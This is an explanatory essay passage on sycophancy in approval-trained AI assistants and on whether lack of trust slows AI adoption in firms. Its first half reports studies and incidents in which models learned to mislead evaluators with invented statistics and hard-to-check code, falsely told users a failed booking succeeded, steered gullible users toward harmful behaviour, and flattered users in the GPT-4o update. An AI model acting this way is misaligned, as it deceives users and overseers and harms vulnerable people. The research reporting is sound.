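Stronger optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, assistants became less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user had suggested, or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to misattribute poems as the user had, and to give kinder feedback on work the user liked. It was already sycophantic when this stage began, so training on approval can't have been the only source of its sycophancy.

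### Approval without better answers

Wrong answers can also win approval by being harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to catch, using two small models that are now well out of date. One answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and the other wrote programs.

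For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. They trained the first on choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares answers from different assistants, and the second on people's evaluations of answers in this task. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

They then asked 35 experienced readers to judge the answers in three minutes each and ten programming students to judge the programs in ten minutes each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether they were looking at output from before or after the training:

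| Task and training signal | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before → after | Evaluators' overall error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena choices | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, evaluations of this task | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

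Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. A developer who watched only approval would have seen steady progress. In the second case, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed.

After training, the first model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and supported them with authoritative-looking invented statistics. The second model's faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed signal, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

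Training rewarded whatever won approval from evaluators who couldn't fully check the work. With unlimited time, they would presumably have caught more errors. Sycophancy has a similar cause, but the experiment didn't test it because the evaluators stated no opinion for the models to agree with.

Williams and colleagues trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asked a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking system returned an error that she couldn't see. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded, and a real user would discover only later that it had failed.

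In another scenario, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use. The trained chatbot encouraged those users and gave the rest appropriate advice. It distinguished them using background information that described the first group as gullible or overdependent. Real users may not be so easy to identify, and the researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable. Still, an assistant's average sycophancy score could look fine while a few vulnerable users get much worse advice. Several of the trained models scored no worse on standard sycophancy tests than before this training.

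### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, that made it far more flattering. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to LaMontagne, it would find a way to tell users they were right even about a risky business idea.

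OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

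OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and published no figures, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs data. The explanation does fit the analysis by Shapira and colleagues. A small bias towards agreement can have a large effect once the signals opposing it lose weight.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the new version's skills and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and their usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

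Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive numbers rather than these impressions.

The trial with users was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, the bias that produced the flattery would also make the trial look successful. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer, but they didn't depend on these ratings.

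OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try new versions early, and revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.

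### How users rate conversations that may harm them

The GPT-4o accounts don't show which conversations users approved of. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from Claude. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so they could analyse real conversations, using a tool that protects users' privacy.

They looked for three kinds of risk. An assistant could distort a user's beliefs about reality, for instance by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. It could make moral judgements for her, such as declaring her partner toxic. Or it could take over personal decisions and actions, for example by writing her messages to an ex word for word. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of the first kind were the most common, occurring in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through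 sycophantic validation, and rarely through outright invention.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation.

The ratings differed when there were signs in the conversation that the harm had actually happened:

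| Type of distortion | Thumbs-up rate when there was only a risk | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The signs of harm in the last two rows often included regret. Some users who had sent a message written by Claude later said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, so they had no reason to rate the conversation lower. As in the feedback experiments by Jones and colleagues, approval fell when people learned the advice had been bad.

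This is only a correlation. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for a complete script may be pleased to get one, and some of those scripts may have been good. The researchers found the same pattern across all subject areas, so it probably can't be explained just by conversations about relationships attracting more appreciative users than conversations about code.

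The mix of rated conversations also changes over time. The share with signs of risk rose during the year, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues couldn't determine why. One possible explanation they suggest is that newer models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer ratings are complaints about them and more concern personal matters. A product's average thumbs-up rate could therefore change even if users' preferences stayed the same.

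User approval doesn't necessarily shape an assistant's behaviour directly. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit the risky behaviours, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected the answers that scored highest. This didn't substantially change the share of risky answers. Including other aims in the reward model's training seems to have offset the preference seen in users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but not enough to steer the assistant away from these behaviours.

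### Measuring sycophancy directly

Developers can also measure sycophancy directly and train against it without waiting for users to complain, as Anthropic reported doing in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Researchers sampled one million conversations from March and April, then filtered for unique users, which left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, or about 6%, people asked for personal guidance.

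An automatic classifier then assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. According to a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall average alone would have hidden these higher rates, which occurred in the areas where users can least easily check an answer.

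Anthropic also created new training data on guidance for two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in relationship guidance half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. This comparison comes from a stress test in which the researchers had the models continue real conversations where earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, then graded the responses. The test shows that the new models recover better from a sycophantic start, but it doesn't measure how often they are sycophantic in ordinary use.

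The developer also wrote the definition of sycophancy, ran the classifier and graded its own models. Experts disagree about what counts as sycophancy, as the survey by Ye and colleagues showed, so another classifier might produce quite different rates. The results don't include user ratings, so we don't know whether people trusted the less sycophantic models any less.

### Will users punish flattery by themselves?

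The problem may correct itself if users dislike obvious flattery and eventually leave an assistant that gives them bad advice. The GPT-4o episode supports the claim about flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes the fault to training on immediate thumbs-ups, which looked good at first but left users dissatisfied over time. A compliment that pleases someone once may irritate her when repeated. But the users who complained may not have been the ones who pressed thumbs-up.

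Users' dislike of obvious flattery also doesn't protect them from subtler agreement. Suppose an assistant corrects 80% of false statements, quietly agrees with 18% and responds to 2% with gushing praise. Annotators prefer quiet agreement to a correction 60% of the time, but prefer gushing praise only 2% of the time. On average, the two kinds of agreement together score slightly lower than corrections. Yet with an optimisation strength of 5, gushing praise disappears and quiet agreement rises from 18% to 63%. Shapira and colleagues explain that strong optimisation depends more on the highest-scoring answers than on the average.

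The second half of the reply is about retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. Evidence on whether people intend to return is mixed. Participants in the quarrel experiments were more willing to return to an assistant that had approved of them, while those making economic decisions were, if anything, slightly less willing to reuse a more sycophantic one. OpenAI plans to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, on the assumption that it is a better guide than a thumbs-up, but neither of its accounts includes retention data.

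Retention can reward accuracy only if users find out which answers were wrong. Someone whose program crashes or whose ticket doesn't exist will probably notice and may switch assistants, but someone whose false belief Claude has confirmed may stay and recommend it to friends. A developer could test how far retention follows accuracy by randomly giving users a more or less sycophantic version for several months and independently checking a sample of the answers. It could then compare retention for the two versions, separately for tasks where errors come to light and tasks where they don't.

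## Is lack of trust what holds back AI adoption in firms?

Reports on AI in business often blame slow adoption on a lack of trust. In McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI*, Prashanth Chandrasekar, who runs Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, says adoption of AI in software development has moved faster than confidence in it. He thinks this gap "is shaping how quickly AI can scale". The reasoning is that a manager who doesn't trust an assistant keeps it away from important work, or has someone check everything it produces, so the firm gains less from it and expands its use more slowly.

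If lack of trust holds back adoption, people who trust an assistant more should use it more as a result. More accurate assistants still might not speed up adoption, because the trust that respondents say they lack may have little to do with accuracy.

### Six per cent or eighty-seven per cent

One of the largest surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covers the general public. Members of representative research panels answered it online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. More than 48,000 people in 47 countries took part (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The university's researchers designed and analysed the study in collaboration with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. They found that 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems (The New Times,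 2025).

Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders worldwide in July 2025. Workato, which sells an automation platform, and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *HBR*, an article for Fortune, that only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents (AI systems that take actions with little human supervision) to run their core business processes autonomously. Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or non-core work.

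A survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS, found a much higher figure. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that 66% said they trusted agentic AI and about three-quarters said they trusted generative AI more broadly.

Stack Overflow ran its latest survey of developers from 23 June to 5 August 2026, according to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and 14,304 people answered a question about how far they trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their own work:

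| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output in 2026, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but the two figures come from different questions. The 87% combines the four answers that begin with "I trust it". Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) asked how much people trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools". About 33% trusted it, 46% distrusted it, and the rest gave neither answer. A developer who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could easily have chosen "I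 trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind.

That answer is also hardly trust as Mayer and colleagues defined it, because a developer who verifies the output has little to lose if it is wrong. Only 39% chose one of the three answers that express trust without mentioning verification, and most of those also set limits on the work.

The share of people who "trust AI" therefore depends heavily on the question:

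| Survey | What respondents trusted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | Agents to run core processes autonomously, fully | 6% |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | AI for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | The accuracy of AI tools' output | 33% |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | AI systems (willing to trust) | 46% |
| SAS | Agentic AI | 66% |
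| Stack Overflow, 2026 | AI output, under any of four conditions | 87% |

The respondents also differed, so wording doesn't explain all of this range. But the business leaders' 6% and the decision-makers' 66% are both results about agents, and the difference doesn't mean that trust in agents rose elevenfold between the two surveys. A lack of full trust also need not stop firms from adopting agents, since managers hire new employees even though few would fully trust one to run a core process alone.

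### Trust as security and governance

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) measures how organisations manage AI, not whether people trust its answers. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the consultancy surveyed people at about 500 organisations who were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or investment decisions. It scored each organisation on a four-level "AI Trust Maturity Model" covering strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on agents. The average score rose from 2.0 in 2025 to 2.3 in 2026, although the controls on agents were new to the model.

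Organisations that had made someone clearly accountable for responsible AI had average "trust" scores of up to 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those that hadn't. A firm might therefore raise its score by appointing a head of AI governance, even if its assistants made as many errors as before and its staff thought no better of them.

When McKinsey asked what most kept organisations from using agents at full scale, nearly two-thirds of respondents chose security and risk. Far fewer chose unclear regulation or the limits of the technology. "Security and risk" could mean leaked customer records, an agent that deletes files, or a wrong figure in a report. McKinsey concludes that firms are limited by their confidence in their own ability to deploy autonomous systems safely, which is a judgement about their controls as much as about the AI.

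When McKinsey asked these respondents about risks, 74% called inaccuracy highly relevant, slightly more than the 72% who said this about cybersecurity. But a firm can consider a risk highly relevant and still adopt AI.

In the Harvard Business Review survey, 31% of leaders named cybersecurity and privacy as a main challenge, compared with 23% for output quality, 22% for business processes that weren't ready and 22% for limited infrastructure. Only 12% felt their controls on risk and governance were fully in place. A more accurate assistant would address the concern about output quality, but it could still expose confidential data, so it would do little for a firm that doesn't want its contracts on another company's servers.

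In Stack Overflow's 2025 developer survey, 87% of respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of AI agents, and 81% about security and privacy. But 53% also agreed that the cost of some agent platforms was a barrier. Another obstacle was company policy: 28% said that strict rules from their IT or security team didn't allow them to use agents, and developers under such a ban can't use them even if they trust them.

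### Who answered, and who paid

These results come mostly from organisations that sell something related to the problem. McKinsey advises firms on AI, and Sonar, whose survey appears below, sells tools for checking code. Stack Overflow offers firms "verified, technical knowledge to boost AI performance and trust" in an advertisement beside *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (Stack Overflow, 2026). It published its 2025 results under the headline *Stack Overflow's 2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low*.

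This can influence which questions a survey includes and which answer becomes the headline, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The headline from the Harvard Business Review survey was the 6% figure, although 72% of leaders thought the benefits of agentic AI outweighed the risks and 86% expected investment in it to increase.

The people who answer surveys on a firm's behalf also may not know what its staff think. A risk manager is likely to mention risk, and an executive may describe official policy while employees use whatever helps them do their work. None of the business surveys matched leaders' answers with those of their own staff.

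Lists of barriers also don't show how many firms would adopt AI if one barrier were removed. The percentages for the four challenges in the Harvard Business Review survey add up to 98% before counting governance, regulation and effects on the workforce, so respondents could almost certainly choose several. Suppose 60 of 100 firms name lack of trust as a barrier, and 45 of those also say that their data isn't ready. If either problem is enough to stop a firm, removing the distrust would let only 15 of them go ahead.

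### Firms that have no use for AI

Surveys of organisations that are already trying to expand their use of AI leave out many of the firms that don't use it. The US Census Bureau, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ask a much wider range of businesses why they don't use AI, and let them answer that they have no use for it. In the Census Bureau's survey in the winter of 2023–24, the most common reason for not using AI was that it didn't apply to the business.

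That result is old, and some of those firms have probably found a use since. An owner who says AI doesn't apply to her business may also have dismissed it because she once got a silly answer from a chatbot. Still, a roofing contractor who sees nothing for an assistant to do won't adopt one just because it becomes more trustworthy. McKinsey's question about barriers to "fully scaling" agents hardly applies to such a firm.

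Lack of trust could therefore slow large firms that are extending AI to riskier work and still be only a minor reason why many small firms don't use AI. Reports on "AI adoption" in general don't distinguish between these two cases.

### Use without trust

Among developers, use rose while trust fell. The figures in the table come from Stack Overflow's annual surveys, as reported in *A look back before we look forward* (Stack Overflow, 2026), The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025), Tech Brew (2025) and TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*:

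| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy | Favourable towards them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | – | – | Over 70% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 31% | Over 70% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 | 83% | Different question | Different question | 62% |

The 2026 figure for use isn't strictly comparable either, because Stack Overflow changed that question too. It asked about "your role at work" instead of the "development process" (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). Stack Overflow also recruits volunteers for the survey, mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Different people answer each year, so some of the fall in trust may reflect who took part.

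Nevertheless, the rise in use from 62% to 79% in a year when trust fell by 10 points is hard to explain if lack of trust is the main thing holding developers back. Trust may still matter, because use might have grown even faster if trust had held up. Employers may also have pushed developers to use the tools, whatever the developers thought of them.

Other surveys show that many people use AI without trusting it. In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% of people used AI regularly and only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In the SAS survey, nearly 90% of decision-makers said that agents played some part in decisions at their organisations, and 66% trusted agentic AI, so more than a fifth of decision-makers didn't trust agentic AI but worked in organisations that used agents in decisions.

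Sonar's survey of more than 1,100 developers found an even wider gap. Sonar surveyed both its own community and other developers in October, according to its *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026). @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that of developers who had tried AI coding tools, 72% used them every day and 58% used AI on mission-critical services. Yet 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly.

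The last figure sounds alarming mainly because of the word "fully". Programmers test and review code even when it was written by colleagues they respect, so most presumably don't fully trust human code either.

### Why a distrusted assistant can be worth using

Suppose a programmer needs $T$ minutes to write a piece of code herself. The assistant takes $g$ minutes to produce a draft, and she needs $c$ minutes to check it. If the draft is wrong, she throws it away and writes the code herself. If the assistant is right with probability $p$, the task takes her on average

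$$g + c + (1-p)\,T$$

minutes with the assistant. This is less than $T$ whenever

$$p > \frac{g + c}{T}$$

For a one-hour task and a five-minute draft, the accuracy she needs depends on how long checking takes:

| Time to check the draft | Accuracy above which the assistant saves time |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17% |
| 10 minutes | 25% |
| 25 minutes | 50% |
| 40 minutes | 75% |
| 55 minutes | Never saves time |

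A programmer who can check a draft in ten minutes should use an assistant even if she expects it to be wrong half the time. She could truthfully tell one survey that she distrusts its accuracy and another that she uses it every day.

Now suppose she can't check the draft, and an undetected error will cost $L$ minutes to repair later. Using the assistant saves time on average only if

$$p > 1 - \frac{T - g}{L}$$

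If fixing an error takes 1,000 minutes, or about two working days, the assistant has to be right at least 94.5% of the time. A person would therefore use the assistant for the first task but not for this one, even if their opinion of it stayed the same.

Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey fits this account. Nearly half of the respondents said their trust depended on being able to verify the output easily. 67% used AI to generate code in areas they already knew and 61% used it to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake can affect customers before anyone notices it.

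The 2025 survey also found strong resistance to using AI for deployment and monitoring, though less than its summary suggests. Stack Overflow reports that 76% of developers had no plans to use AI for this, but that percentage counts only developers who wanted to keep AI away from at least one task. Based on Stack Overflow's response counts, about 65% of those who answered the question about deployment had no such plans.

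The argument that distrust slows adoption is strongest where errors are serious and hard to catch. The Harvard Business Review survey is consistent with this, since the leaders it surveyed kept agents mainly to routine or supervised work. But this also means a firm could expand its use of AI by making errors easier to catch or undo, even if nobody's opinion of the assistant improved.

### Do people check what they distrust?

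Many developers don't always check AI-generated code even though they don't fully trust it. In the Sonar survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust the code, and only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to a project's shared code). At least 48% therefore neither fully trusted it nor always checked it. Reviewing takes effort, and 38% found AI-generated code more work to review than code written by people.

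In the study by Gillespie and colleagues, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI, according to The New Times. They may rely on unchecked output only for trivial tasks, and those who never check may not notice their mistakes. But given these habits, the 46% who were willing to trust AI is a poor guide to how many people act as if they trust it.

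When people do check AI output, its unreliability partly results in extra work instead of non-use. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Of employed developers, 96% used at least one AI tool at work. Yet 58% of developers needed more time to review AI output, and 42% needed more time to correct or rewrite it. Among regular users, 76% still thought that AI made their coding and development faster.

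Even if almost everyone at a firm uses an AI assistant, the firm could still lose much of the benefit because employees spend time checking its answers. A manager who counts only how many people have used the assistant would miss this problem, but might notice it by looking at the hours saved. Whether greater trust would safely recover the time spent checking depends on how many errors the checking finds.

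### Does more trust lead to more use?

People who use AI more frequently seem to distrust it somewhat less. In a short survey published in March, Stack Overflow (2026) asked what got in the way of learning with AI. "Lack of trust in the results" was the top barrier for both daily users (38%) and weekly users (47%). The daily users who named it still used AI every day, so a "barrier" in this survey may do little to limit use.

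The difference in trust between daily and weekly users is also hard to interpret. Distrust might have kept weekly users from using AI more. But daily users may have come to trust AI by learning which tasks it handles well, and developers whose code is easy to test have reason both to trust AI more and to use it more often.

Comparisons between countries also don't show whether low trust reduces AI use. According to HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* (2025), 50% of Australians used AI regularly and 36% were willing to trust it, both well below the figures for all 47 countries. Low trust may have reduced use, but the effect could also run the other way, or training could affect both. Gillespie and colleagues report in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that people in advanced economies have less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones.

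None of these surveys measured both trust and use in the same people or firms at two different times, so they can't show which changed first. A panel survey that did would be better evidence, but it could still be misleading. If an employer bought a much better assistant, trust and use would both rise, even if neither had affected the other.

Some experiments come closer to linking trust with behaviour. In one by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more accepted more of their answers. But these participants already had access to the chatbot. Trust may well affect how people use an assistant once they have one, but this is little evidence about whether a firm will buy one or let staff use it for payroll.

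Randomised trials inside firms could show whether lack of trust holds back AI adoption. Libnanews describes a February 2025 paper that combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed American company, with 4,867 developers. The researchers randomly chose who would get access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and estimated that using it increased the number of tasks completed per week by about 26%. Some developers with access didn't use it, and asking everyone about trust beforehand would have shown whether low ratings predicted who wouldn't.

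To test whether trust itself affects adoption, researchers would have to change trust without changing the assistant. They could give everyone in a firm access, show the assistant's record on the firm's past tasks to a randomly chosen half, and then track both groups' trust and use for several months. Better automated tests would be a less suitable treatment because they make an assistant more useful even to people whose trust in it hasn't increased. Showing an accurate record could also lower trust, and researchers would then want to check whether use fell too.

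### When low trust is justified

If an assistant often makes mistakes in the work people give it, low trust may be accurate, and a campaign to raise trust would do harm. Developers can spot these mistakes more easily than most users because they can run the code. Finding errors may have lowered their trust, as feedback did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. This could explain why developers' trust fell as more of them used AI.

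What developers reported in 2025 supports this explanation. When Stack Overflow asked about frustrations with AI tools, 66% chose "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Among professional developers, 29% thought the tools handled complex tasks well and 41% thought they handled them badly. (Stack Overflow's commentary presents the 29% as the share who believed that AI struggled with such tasks, but its own table shows that these are the people who were satisfied.)

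Small error rates also add up over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes only 36% of 20-step tasks without an error. At 99% per step, it completes 82%. A developer may therefore be impressed by an agent's individual answers and still be right not to let it finish a long task unsupervised.

How much users should trust an assistant also depends on how well they would do without it. In the JetBrains survey, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 21% of developers with over ten years' experience highly distrusted AI's accuracy, compared with 18% of those in their first five years.

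This caution may be reasonable. Libnanews also describes an experiment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks between February and June 2025. The tasks came from large projects that the developers had known for five years on average, and AI slowed them down, whereas the company trials found a 26% gain. Both sets of results predate current assistants, which may do much better on the same work, so distrust that was justified in early 2025 may now be too strong.

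The surveys can't show whether developers' trust is well calibrated. "Somewhat distrust" doesn't correspond to any particular error rate, and frustration with almost-right code doesn't measure how often the code is wrong. Researchers would need to ask developers to estimate the chance that each piece of AI-generated code is correct, then test the same code. A firm could do this with its own repositories by comparing the estimates with the bugs that turn up.
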